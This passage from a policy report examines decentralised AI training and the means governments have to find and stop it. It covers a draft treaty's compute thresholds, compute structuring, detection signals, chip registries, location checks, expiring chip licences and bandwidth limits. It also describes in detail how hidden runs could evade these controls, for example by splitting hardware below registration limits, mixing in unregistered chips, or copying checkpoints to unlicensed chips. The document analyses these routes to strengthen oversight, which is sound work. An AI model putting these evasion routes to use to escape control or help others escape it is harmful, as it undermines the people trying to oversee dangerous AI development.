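If each participant holds one stage, an attacker could leave and rejoin under new names until they had collected every stage. The proposal prevents this by changing the weights about every 30 seconds without changing the model's output. Suppose the first stage multiplies its input by 6 and the second multiplies the result by 5, so the model multiplies by 30. The network picks a random number, say 2, then multiplies the first stage by 2 and divides the second by 2. This gives 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Next it picks 3, giving 36 and about 0.83. An attacker who took the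 first stage at the start and the second stage after both changes would have 6 and about 0.83, which multiply to 5 instead of 30.

With single numbers the attacker could easily correct the mistake. In a real model a matrix takes the place of the random number. This is a square table of numbers that may have 2,048 rows and columns, so the attacker would need to work out about 4 million numbers. The participants delete each matrix after using it. The attacker could also try to repair the mismatched model with more training, but in the experiments this took at least 60 per cent of the text needed to train a model from scratch.

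After 10,000 such changes, two small models with half a billion and one billion weights predicted text as well as before. The changes made output take about 3 per cent longer to produce. However, Long and colleagues simulated the whole network on a single machine, and their security argument depends on most participants being honest and an attacker having only a small share of the computers.

Authorities would find a network like this hard to search. Police who seized machines from different stages on different days could not assemble the model or examine it. The paper warns that the method prevents people from inspecting or disabling the weights, and that it could help someone run a harmful service "without fear of takedown".

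But the method would also remove the main obstacle to a lasting halt, which is widespread copies of the model. No participant could leave with a working model, whereas every Covenant-72B peer could. If a whole stage went offline, nobody could download the missing weights from a public website the way they could with an open-weight model. The network would need to retrain that stage or find a backup with all the stages saved at the same point in training.

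Whether a halt lasted would therefore depend on the backups. If one organisation kept a complete backup, it could restart the model, but the model would no longer be unextractable. The participants could instead agree to save their own stages at the same moment. They could then restart if at least one participant from every stage returned with a backup, so to prevent a restart an authority would need to secure all the backups of any one stage.

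### The gap to the largest training runs

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train. That is about 1,000 times as many as Covenant-72B and 16,000 times as many as Pluralis-8B. To do as much training as Grok 4 in the time Covenant-72B took, Covenant AI would have needed about 140,000 B200 GPUs instead of 135. At eight GPUs per peer, that is nearly 18,000 peers. A Bittensor subnet has room for at most 192, according to CVJ.CH.

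Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* found that the computation in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020. According to BTC-ECHO's summary, it was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading centralised models. If both trends continued, the gap in computation would shrink by a factor of four each year and close in about five years.

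Decentralised runs are very unlikely to keep growing 20-fold a year for five years, because that would multiply the computation by 3.2 million. Covenant AI would need more than 400 million of the same B200 GPUs for a run of the same length. Faster chips and longer runs would reduce the number, but hardly enough. Decentralised runs grew quickly partly because they started very small. Epoch AI also concluded that catching up was technically feasible but would take enormous resources. It estimated that Templar, the training network behind Covenant-72B, had about a three-hundredth of the throughput of a leading data centre.

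Matching the size of an existing training run, such as Grok 4's, is much easier for a decentralised run than catching up with the largest runs as they grow. At 20-fold growth a year, decentralised runs would reach the size of Grok 4's in a little over two years. A run that size would still need around 140,000 of today's GPUs, but a well-funded network might conceivably attract them.

### Whether to worry now

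Someone who wanted a powerful model that nobody could switch off would gain little from a run like Covenant-72B, because they could download a far better open-weight model, such as the Chinese ones that can already find software vulnerabilities. Until decentralised runs produce better models than companies give away, they add little to the danger that published weights already pose. The runs also depend on companies that a government can identify, and their organisers advertise them.

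There are still good reasons to prepare. Governments are slow to write rules and build expertise, so two or three years of warning is not much. The technical obstacles may also shrink as models grow. Avraham and colleagues calculate that doubling the width of a model's layers doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computing within each stage, so a bigger model needs less bandwidth for the same amount of computing. They tested this only on models of up to 8.6 billion weights, and larger stages take longer to download and average. If they are right, though, the number of willing contributors will limit these runs more than internet bandwidth will.

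Comparing decentralised runs with Grok 4 could also understate the risk, because a group need not train a model from scratch. It could start with a strong open-weight model, already close to the frontier, and improve it by reinforcement learning, which is easier than pretraining to spread across scattered machines. This would take far less computing than training the original model. A regulator that watched only for enormous decentralised pretraining runs would miss such a project.

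The most useful early sign that runs are becoming harder to interrupt would be the loss of a central function, such as validation or storage. A run ten times larger than Covenant-72B would still be easy to interrupt if all its updates passed through one storage company. It would be a much bigger change if a run the size of Covenant-72B had no validator, storage company or foundation. Whether a law could reach such a run would depend on who the government could order to stop under that law.

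### Why people want decentralised training

Supporters see the concentration of AI in a few companies as a danger in itself. According to BTC-ECHO, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, calls decentralised training a "political technology" because it lets people outside the big technology companies take part. Many people and universities own GPUs, but too few or too scattered for conventional training. Agora shows that such machines can do useful work together, though the result is modest.

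Another aim is shared ownership, which would let the people who train a model decide how to use it and share the income. Covenant AI released its weights under an open licence, which lets everyone benefit but leaves contributors with nothing to sell. Long and colleagues argue that people won't spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model that anyone can copy, so contributors need unextractable weights in order to charge for access. Unextractable weights would therefore make it possible to fund the training, and they would also make the model hard for police to seize.

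Hospitals and governments could also help train a model while keeping private data on their own machines, but neither run tested this. Each run used public web text that its company had prepared. Gauntlet would make private data awkward to use, because the validator has to see some of a peer's assigned text to check the peer's work.

The strongest reason for decentralised training may be that it helps prevent a single party from switching a model off. After the sudden withdrawal of Fable 5, a hospital in France might reasonably prefer a model that no foreign government or company can take away. Any open-weight model that the hospital runs on its own hardware offers this protection, however the developer trained it. Decentralised training also protects the model during training, when a company or government could otherwise stop the work before there were any weights to publish.

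The same protection would apply to a dangerous model, since a network has no means of distinguishing justified orders from abusive ones. Long and colleagues suggest that a diverse group of participants should jointly monitor a model and enforce rules on its use. Agora's credentials might be adapted for this. Seven organisations in different countries could renew them instead of one Authorizer, and a machine could stay in the network as long as any three renewed its credential. Stopping the model would take five refusals, so a broad group could do it but no government could do it alone. In a network like Covenant-72B's, though, a peer could ignore its expired credential and carry on with its own copy, so the arrangement would work only if no participant could run the model alone. The seven organisations might also take days to agree in an emergency that lasted hours.

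## A proposed treaty and the problem of finding undeclared runs

Covenant AI and Pluralis publicised their training runs because they wanted strangers to join. A developer breaking a ban on large runs would keep its run secret, and someone would have to find it before anyone could order it to stop. The most detailed proposal for such a ban is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman and Barnett work. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the treaty's premise that catastrophe is the most likely outcome if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods.

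*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to agree to this yet. The draft is worth studying even for people who reject its premise, because it is, in Rahman's view, the most restrictive proposal of its kind. A distributed training run that could escape its limits could probably escape weaker ones too.

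### What the treaty would ban

The draft relies on compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which legal duties apply. It measures a training run by its total arithmetic operations, or FLOP. According to Rahman's summary of the two laws, the European Union and California already use such thresholds, but theirs are higher and trigger much lighter duties.

| Rule | Threshold (operations) | What happens above it |
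|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, monitored runs | 10²² | The run needs approval and inspection |
| Draft treaty, further training of an existing model | 10²³ | Ban |
| Draft treaty, new models | 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | The developer must evaluate the model's safety and have testers attack it |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The developer must publish safety information and report incidents |

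Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10²³ operations and Pluralis-8B about 3 × 10²², so both would fall into the monitored band. Their organisers would have had to submit all code and data in advance and use only approved training methods. American and Chinese inspectors present at the training facility would both have had to agree in writing before the run began. It is hard to see how a run with dozens of sites and a changing membership could meet that condition. Grok 4 took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 500 times the level above which the treaty would ban training.

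The limit is lower for existing models because open-weight models are already in circulation. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10²⁴ operations by mid-2025. They accept that nobody can stop people from using the published ones, but they want to prevent large improvements to them. A group improving a strong open-weight model by reinforcement learning would therefore reach the ban with a tenth of the computing allowed to a group starting from scratch.

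Scher and colleagues would prefer to set limits by what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use computation as a substitute that inspectors can measure. However, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a cluster of 16 chips would be as useful after three years as one of 432 chips is today, and inspectors would have to monitor individual chips to keep up. The treaty therefore also bans research into more efficient training methods. Scher and colleagues say such a ban would normally be a bad idea but is necessary here.

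### Registering the chips

To enforce the limits on training, the coalition would first have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would count as a "covered chip cluster". Within 120 days, each country would have to move all such clusters into declared facilities and hand over a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Even broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors had certified that they had been destroyed.

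Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller clusters might have to move into them, because inspectors can visit only a limited number of sites.

The two kinds of limit support each other. Sixteen H100s running at their full theoretical speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, and real runs are slower. A single unregistered cluster therefore can't break the ban in a reasonable time, and hobbyists with a few graphics cards are unlikely to reach even the monitored band by accident.

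Each Covenant-72B peer would have had to register on its own. A peer had at least eight B200 chips, equivalent to about 18 H100s based on the speeds in Rahman's study.

### What would happen after a breach

A government that discovers an unapproved run above 10²² operations must halt it and report it to the treaty's technical body. The run can resume only if that body agrees. The body can also pause an approved run if the model shows worrying abilities. Investigators would not have to prove what the developer intended, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. The clause on halting a run does not specify what should happen to the run's checkpoints, which the developer would need to resume it.

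If a government refuses to act, the other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project themselves. Scher and colleagues note that chips in declared facilities are easier to watch, and easier to disable if a country persists in violating the treaty. The threat of disruption is credible against a few large buildings, but much less so against hardware in hundreds of ordinary ones.

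The treaty's governing council would at first have only two members, the United States and China. It would approve short-notice inspections by consensus, which could let either country block an inspection of itself. The draft partly compensates by having both countries run their own verification in parallel, including through their intelligence agencies.

### Compute structuring

Compute structuring is the splitting of a run or its hardware into parts below a threshold. The name comes from banking, where "structuring" means breaking up a payment to avoid the reporting rules for large sums. Kryś and colleagues list compute structuring among the main risks of distributed training.

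The proposed treaty forbids spreading a training run across several sites to avoid its rules. It counts chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they are "networked to perform workloads together". The last condition covers a scattered run however slow its connections are. Governments also promise not to break up existing clusters to avoid registration.

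It is hard to prove that separate clusters belong together, because the owner of one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the drafters chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than almost any connection outside a data centre, and developers generally considered ordinary internet connections too slow for training large models. DiLoCo and its successors have undermined that assumption.

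Rahman estimated in May 2026 that a determined developer could exceed the treaty's, the EU's and California's thresholds with scattered hardware below the registration limit, at extra cost. His simulator extrapolates from results for models of at most 16 billion weights and 16 replicas, by as much as 300-fold in model size and 250-fold in the number of replicas. Covenant-72B, which appeared after he had built the first version of the simulator, outperformed several of his assumptions. On the other hand, he assumes that the developer has enough good training text, which is doubtful for the largest runs. He considers the general conclusion robust but the figures above 10²⁶ operations very uncertain.

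A developer's incentive to hide a training run by spreading out the computing depends on the law. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a training run of that size, and the law lets the run go ahead. A company would be foolish to pay several times as much for its computing just to avoid filing reports. Rahman agrees that the extra cost is unattractive at present. The treaty would change this by leaving developers no legal way to train a large model.

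### Signals of a hidden run

A large training site produces many signals that make it easy to notice. Spreading out the hardware nearly eliminates some of these signals but strengthens others.

Electricity use is the best example of a signal that weakens when computing is spread out. A site that draws 100 megawatts needs a major grid connection, so the utility and usually the local authorities know about it before it opens. About 9,000 clusters at the treaty's registration limit would together draw the same power, but each one's electricity bill would look like that of an ordinary small business.

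Buildings and heat also become harder to detect as clusters get smaller. Satellites can photograph the construction of a data centre over months, and infrared sensors can pick up its waste heat, but a cluster of 16 chips fits in a room.

Outsiders can't see most of the network traffic from a run inside one building because it travels over internal cables. Synchronous runs across several large sites need conspicuous fibre connections, but low-communication runs can use ordinary ones. Nearly all internet traffic is encrypted, so investigators could see only its volume and route.

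Chip purchases are harder to hide by spreading the computing out. An order for thousands of advanced chips stands out, and a distributed run needs even more chips than a centralised one. Purchases provide weaker evidence for chips delivered before anyone kept records.

A developer can also rent chips, which gives the cloud company some information about its customer. The US Commerce Department proposed making cloud companies check the identity of anyone renting enough computing to train a large model, and so did SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, pointed out in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* that customers can also learn from the threshold in such a rule how small to keep each part of a run. A company renting out most of the hardware for the run would still notice, but if the parts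 were spread across several companies, they would need to pool their records.

Spreading out the computers also increases the chance that staff will report the project, because it takes more people to install and repair the machines. But they must know enough to report something useful, and an electrician who connects one rack of computers may not know that a training run exists.

Secrecy also limits who can take part. Covenant-72B attracted its peers by letting anyone join, and an investigator could have joined too. An open run like this can hardly be kept secret, though it may be hard to stop if nobody controls it. A hidden run has to rely on hardware and people its organisers control or trust, so it is likely to have someone in charge whom an authority could order to stop once the run was found.

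### Rahman's assessment of countermeasures

Rahman rated six possible measures on how well they would work if governments introduced them and how much they would burden everyone else. The ratings are his judgements and do not come from tests.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
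| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Limit on memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Bandwidth caps | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

A **chip registry** would require owners to report when they acquire, transfer or scrap a chip. It works well against scattered training because a scattered run needs more chips than a centralised one. This rating depends on chips also being able to confirm their own location, which most existing ones cannot do.

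A registry has to find nearly all the existing chips as well as the new ones. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Suppose the world has 10 million advanced chips and the registry finds 99 per cent of them. The remaining 100,000 are six times as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a model whose training compute was 38 times the treaty's ban threshold. The coalition would search for existing chips with sales records, mandatory reports, power data, inspections and intelligence work, but it is doubtful that 120 days would be enough. Rahman adds that a developer could combine registered chips with older, unregistered ones, because recent training methods tolerate mixed hardware.

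**Whistleblower rewards.** The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 per cent of the resulting penalty and protects them from retaliation. The programme has recovered billions of dollars. In 2026 the US Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training runs, which would need no new technology and could begin at once. He rates its effectiveness against states as low because a foreign government's employees are hard to reach, and a reward is little use to those who can't safely leave the country.

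The draft treaty originally defined a cluster by its speed alone. Chips with the same speed can have very different amounts of memory, and memory determines how large a model a cluster can hold. Rahman's study led MIRI to add a limit of 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. A cluster that exceeded either limit would have to be registered.

The amendment would force a hidden run to use about five times as many sites to reach the same model quality. MIRI wrote in April 2026 that it would also nearly double the cost, while Rahman estimated in a May paper that the cost would rise by roughly 50 per cent for a run of 10²⁵ operations. The extra sites are probably more useful than the extra cost, because each site creates purchases, visits and people who know about it. MIRI's statement that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole" is too strong. Rahman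 himself writes that it makes evasion more expensive and complicated, but not impossible.

Rivals can agree to **short-notice inspections**, as the United States and Russia did when they inspected each other's nuclear facilities 18 times a year between 2011 and 2022. Records or equipment found at one site could lead inspectors to the others. Inspectors need some reason to choose that first site, so Rahman wants inspections alongside the other measures. He recommends visiting suspected sites at the same time, because the newest training methods allow a run to continue after losing some of its sites.

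Rahman would add ordinary financial investigation. Banks already look for customers who split large payments into smaller ones, and auditors could look for organisations that buy far more computing hardware than their declared business needs. He thinks spending on this scale by a private company in a market economy would be easy to detect, but a government can pay from a secret budget.

He rejects limiting internet speeds. The measure is rated highly in the table because it would hinder a hidden run, but each cluster holds hardware worth hundreds of thousands of dollars, and its owner could easily afford a better connection. To make the limit effective, a government would have to cut household internet speeds far below present levels or audit an enormous number of customers.

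Monitoring traffic also fails because harmless users vastly outnumber guilty ones. Suppose a country has 100,000 legitimate small clusters and 100 that belong to a hidden run, and a detector flags half of the hidden ones and 1 per cent of the others. It would produce 50 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones, so about 20 of every 21 inspections would find nothing. Rahman thinks even that much accuracy is unlikely with encrypted traffic, although he accepts that further research might change this.

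### The odds of finding one site

Simple arithmetic supports the claim that many sites are hard to keep secret. Suppose a run uses 100 sites and each has a 1 per cent chance of exposure while the run lasts. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 100 stay secret is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent, so the probability that at least one is exposed is about 63 per cent. If the run lasted twice as long at the same rate of risk, the probability of at least one exposure would be about 87 per cent.

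The length of a hidden run depends partly on the treaty. Rahman uses a model in which a run is no longer worth continuing once a later one, with better chips, better software and more money, would overtake it. At today's rates of progress, that happens after about four and a half months. He assumes the treaty would slow progress enough to make a two-year run worthwhile. This would give both the hidden developer and investigators more time.

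The assumption that sites are exposed independently favours the investigators. The sites may share a supplier, a manager or a protecting government, so that either all of them are exposed or none are. In the extreme case, the only risk is one informer who knows about every site and has a 1 per cent chance of talking. Each site still has a 1 per cent chance of exposure, but the chance that investigators find at least one is also 1 per cent, instead of 63 per cent. A state project is closer to this case than a private one, because the same security service protects every site.

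Finding a site also does not halt the run. In the independent case, investigators can expect to find one site out of 100. Closing it would slow a run based on Decoupled DiLoCo by about 1 per cent and leave a complete copy of the model at many of the others. The discovery matters only if the seller's records, the payments or the people who installed the machines lead investigators to other sites. The authority must therefore choose between closing the first site at once, which warns the organisers, and watching it while the run continues.

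### Six layers of verification

Governments would need to both check declared data centres and search for hidden ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into these two tasks and describes six largely independent ways to approach it. It covers operations with thousands of chips running for months, and draws on 18 interviews with experts.

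1. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do.
2. Devices on the cables between chips could copy the data passing through, to check it against the work the owner declared.
3. Sensors could measure a data centre's power use and other physical signs, while inspectors repeat samples of the declared work on computers they trust.
4. Whistleblower programmes could encourage staff to report violations.
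5. Inspectors could interview staff and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies could use informers, intercepted communications and other sources.

Inspectors can use the sensors to compare the computing a company declares with the computing it does. If the declared work should use 60 per cent of the company's chip capacity, but the power meters suggest 90 per cent, inspectors know that a third of the computing is unaccounted for. Repeating part of the declared training shows whether the company described it truthfully.

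Baker and colleagues say that any one of the layers, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would cover one another's weaknesses. The technical layers are far from fully developed. Baker and colleagues expect that people could get around them until researchers solve many problems, including how to make sensors and chips that two rival states would both trust.

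A scattered run poses a more basic problem, because cable taps and power sensors have to be installed at known sites and cannot reveal undeclared ones. The layers that rely on people can be used against hidden sites immediately, but nobody knows how effective they would be. Whistleblowing depends on how many people know about the run and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well they lie. Baker and colleagues include large, decentralised collections of chips among the things that verifiers must rule out. A run spread across very small sites could therefore escape most of the checks that would make a declared data centre trustworthy.

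### Whether control would have to cover all computing

Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at the Georgia Institute of Technology, thinks the whole approach misunderstands what it is trying to control. *Rethinking AI Governance* (Mueller, 2024) argues that what people call AI is an application of a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software. Controlling it would require controlling chip production, the internet, cloud companies, data and software all at once. No state has that much authority, he argues, and trying to acquire it would restrict free expression, competition and innovation. Some proposals would also concentrate power to an extraordinary degree, which could backfire on the people who made them.

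The obvious reply is that regulators don't need to control all computing, because advanced training uses an unusual part of it. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* argues for governing compute partly because that part is conspicuous. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) likewise calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify, since even developers cannot reliably check many properties of their models. The treaty would leave laptops and office servers alone, and Baker and colleagues limit their study to large operations partly to avoid intruding on small ones.

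This reply was stronger when training needed one enormous site. As developers become able to train a model across smaller sites, a regulator has to watch more ordinary computing, and the system of control comes closer to the one Mueller describes. The draft treaty already partly fits that description, with a chip registry, supervised transfers, limits on publishing research and checks on the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do that research. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring consumer computers might be impossible and would be morally undesirable. They also accept that their plan could help authoritarian governments, but they think an uncontrolled race is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. That comparison will not persuade anyone who doubts that superintelligence is near.

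Ball makes a narrower objection, that compute thresholds are a reasonable way to make a few leading companies talk to the government but a poor basis for lasting regulation. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold covers more small developers. If the government raises the threshold to spare them, more efficient models with dangerous abilities fall below it. Ball noted that 18 months after GPT-4's release, models with 8 billion weights matched it on important tests, although he put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion weights. Models can also become more capable without a larger training run by reasoning for longer before answering.

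The treaty's cluster limit illustrates his point. It seemed generous when a standard server had eight H100s, but a server with eight B200s already exceeds it. In a few years, ordinary research groups may have to register equipment that nobody would consider large.

Ball also expected decentralised training to improve, because nearly everyone in AI would benefit from it. He was unsure whether a run could span different owners' machines or different kinds of chips. Covenant-72B has since been trained across different owners' machines, and Google has trained across different kinds of chips in experiments, both at far below the scale of the leading models. He thought training across millions of personal devices was unlikely, and no run since has come close to that.

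He recommends that governments assume they do not control AI and build institutions that can cope with its effects. Otherwise, he warns, they may repeat the war on drugs and drive development out of sight. A reader who replied on Hyperdimensional accepted that decentralised training threatens thresholds but argued that laws need enforcement, and that the alternatives to controlling chips are controlling ideas, which is very hard, or controlling people, who have rights. Shutting off a company's data centre is a milder penalty than imprisoning its employees. If chips become harder to regulate, governments that still want to enforce a ban may turn to harsher methods.

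Scher and colleagues propose two ways to deal with outdated thresholds. The head of the treaty's technical body could change them immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days without the council's approval, and the research ban is meant to stop models from becoming more efficient. But frequent changes would make planning difficult for honest laboratories, and a research ban requires governments to supervise what scientists study and publish. The treaty thus addresses Ball's objection by allowing much more of the control that Mueller warns about.

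## Chips that report their location or need a licence to run

A developer can hide a training run by avoiding large buildings and spreading out its purchases, but it still needs chips. Some researchers therefore want to build controls, called hardware-enabled mechanisms, into the chips, where they would work as well in a rented office as in a data centre. A chip might report its location, stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence, or block fast data exchange with chips outside an approved group.

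These features differ in readiness, though policy papers often discuss them as if they were equally ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale: currently deployable, near-term, requires research and development, or speculative. The last column below gives its ratings.

| Mechanism | Helps to detect a run? | Helps to halt a run? | On chips sold in 2026? | Readiness |
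|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location checks by signal delay | Yes | Only if the chip locks itself after a failed check | Partly, as tracking software and the security hardware it uses | Near-term, if done in software |
| Licences that expire | Somewhat, because owners must request renewals | Yes | No | Requires research and development |
| Limits on fast connections | No | No, but they make large clusters harder to build | No | Speculative |

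### Checking location by signal delay

GPS may seem the obvious way to locate a chip, but equipment costing about $200 can fake its signals, which may not reach the inside of a data centre anyway. Brass and Aarne (2024), in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, recommend measuring how long a message takes to reach the chip and return:

1. The chip holds a secret key that its owner cannot read. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
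2. The chip signs the number with its key and returns it. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents the owner from preparing the answer in advance.
3. The landmark measures the time this took. At 5 microseconds per kilometre of fibre each way, an answer that arrives after 4 milliseconds comes from at most 400 kilometres away.
4. Other landmarks repeat the measurement, and software works out where the chip could be.

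A landmark in Singapore could use response times to check that a chip sold to a local company was still in the region. If someone had smuggled the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, its answer would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre. The owner can delay an answer, which makes a chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. The method is therefore better at confirming that a chip is near a landmark than at finding one whose owner doesn't cooperate.

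Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route, so the results are imprecise. Brass and Aarne put the margin of error at 10 to 1,000 kilometres, depending on the method. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). This is usually precise enough to identify the country, unless the data centre is close to a border. Regulators could narrow the estimate by assuming typical internet delays, but a smuggler could then use a private fibre line to respond faster than expected. Brass and Aarne think the checks would deter most smugglers but not a technically advanced adversary.

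Brass and Aarne estimate that a software-only system for location checks would need several dozen landmarks and cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a small team of software engineers built a prototype for Nvidia's H100 in a few weeks, using existing software. The method could therefore work on many chips that have already been exported.

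Location checks would help most with finding the sites of a scattered training run. Sixteen chips in a rented office would be as easy to find as 16 in a data centre, provided they responded to the checks. Chips that stopped responding would also give investigators a reason to look, although some would be broken or in storage. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using the checks first, then video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong.

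A location check doesn't show what a chip is computing or who is using it. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and those chips would correctly report that location. The check also doesn't stop anything by itself. Brass and Aarne mention "region locking", in which a chip disables itself if it cannot verify its location, but this would need further controls on the chip.

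### Licences that expire

Kulp and colleagues, working at RAND, proposed a scheme in 2024 called offline licensing, in which a chip slows to 1 per cent of its normal performance when its licence expires. Schemes of this kind would work roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip, so that the chip can recognise the authority's signature.
2. Before a licence expires, the chip generates a random number. The owner sends it to the authority with a request for renewal.
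3. If the authority agrees, it signs a new licence for that chip and that number, valid for a set time or amount of computation.
4. The chip checks the signature and begins the new allowance. It rejects an old licence because the number is wrong.
5. If no valid licence arrives in time, the chip slows down or stops.

An expiring licence works like a dead man's switch, because the chip stops unless the authority renews the licence. Disconnecting the chip doesn't help the owner, since the licence still expires. If the authority relied on sending a stop command instead, the owner could block it, because the owner controls the cables.

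The authority could halt a run by refusing to renew its chips' licences, and the renewal requests would also give it a list of active chips. To stop a particular run, however, the authority has to know which chips the run is using. If it finds one site of a hidden run, it can refuse renewals there, but the other sites will keep getting theirs unless investigators can connect them to the first. Licences for a set amount of computation might help, since the authority could add up each customer's requests across all its sites. This would make compute structuring harder, unless the developer used many front companies.

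An expired licence also leaves the weights intact. If the chips slowed to 1 per cent of their normal speed, a run with 100 days left would take another 27 years, but its owner could still copy the latest checkpoint and load it onto chips that don't need a licence.

No AI chip on sale in 2026 needs a licence of this kind, though some of the necessary technology exists. Nvidia's H100 contains a key added during manufacture, checks that its firmware (the basic software that runs the chip) is genuine, and can prove its condition to another computer. Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design that would spread thousands of small locks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand locks would use 400 million transistors, 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100.

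The main difficulty is securing the lock against an owner who has the chip for years and can attack it with laboratory equipment. The survey cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. If work began at the end of 2026, licensed chips would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

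### When an authority stops renewing

Suppose licences last 30 days and their expiry dates are evenly spread, so that one-thirtieth of the licensed chips need their licences renewed each day. A developer's training run uses chips of equal speed, 40 per cent of which predate the scheme and need no licence. The training method can continue after losing machines, as Decoupled DiLoCo can. On day 0 the authority stops renewing licences.

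| Day | Chips still running | Work done since day 0, in days at full speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 80% | 9 |
| 15 | 70% | 12.75 |
| 20 | 60% | 16 |
| 30 | 40% | 21 |
| 60 | 40% | 33 |

The effect depends heavily on when the authority acts. If the run had 10 days of work left, the refusal would delay it by only about a day, and it would finish a little after day 11. If it had 40 days left, it would finish between days 77 and 78, a delay of more than five weeks. The run could continue indefinitely on the old chips. If every chip needed a licence, it would stop completely after only 15 more days' worth of work.

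If 40 per cent of chips were old, unlicensed ones, they would usually provide less than 40 per cent of the computing, because newer chips are usually faster. If the licensed chips were 2.25 times as fast, roughly the difference between Nvidia's B200 and H100, the old chips would provide only about 23 per cent. This share would fall further as the old chips wore out. A licensing scheme therefore works better the longer it has been in force, so a government would have to introduce it years before it was needed.

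A shorter licence would slow the run sooner. If licences lasted one day, only the old chips would still be running after 24 hours, and the run with 10 days of work left would finish on about day 24 instead of day 11.

But a chip would stop when its licence expired, whether the authority had refused to renew it or the licensing service had broken down. Suppose the service fails for 12 hours, and owners normally renew on the day a licence expires. With one-day licences, half the licensed chips would stop, which is 30 per cent of all the chips in the example. With 30-day licences, 1 per cent of all the chips would stop. The failure would affect every other customer using licensed chips, including hospitals and banks.

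Owners could renew a week early, so that no failure shorter than a week would stop a chip, but a deliberate refusal would then also have no effect for the first week. A fail-closed licensing scheme has to trade reliability against the speed of a halt, as OpenAI's Control Room does, but a licensing failure could affect a whole country instead of one company's research.

Misuse involves a similar trade-off. If licences were short-lived, an official who withheld them to punish a company or a foreign government could do serious damage within a day. Licences lasting 30 days would give the victims some time to go to court or negotiate, but they would give the same extra time to a developer rushing to finish a dangerous model.

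### Limits on fast connections

Large training clusters depend on very fast connections between chips. Kulp and colleagues also proposed a "Fixed Set" mechanism to limit them:

1. The manufacturer or an authority approves a group of chips, called a pod.
2. Chips in the pod identify one another and exchange data at full speed.
3. When a chip communicates with anything outside the pod, its own hardware restricts the speed.

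One proposal, from a US Bureau of Industry and Security request for comment, would limit a chip group's outside connections to 1 gigabyte (8 gigabits) per second. Nvidia's chips already have fast connections within a group, but nothing in them enforces such a limit.

The bandwidth limit would make it harder to join small groups of chips into one ordinary cluster. It would do little against low-communication training, which Rahman models over connections of 100 megabits per second, one-eightieth of the proposed limit. He estimates that a developer could reach 10²⁴ operations, the draft treaty's limit for new models, with two sites of 16 H100s each and $1.6 million of hardware. Reaching 10²⁵ operations would take 34 sites with 16 of Nvidia's GH200 chips each and about $31 million. If each site were an approved pod, both runs would be well within the bandwidth limit.

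A limit strict enough to stop these runs would give an expensive chip a slower connection than many homes have, and would disrupt much ordinary work. The survey found no analysis of what speed would prevent leading-edge training without restricting legitimate scientific computing. The mechanism would not detect or halt an existing run, and it might push developers towards scattered runs, which are harder to find.

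### US legislation on chip location and smuggling

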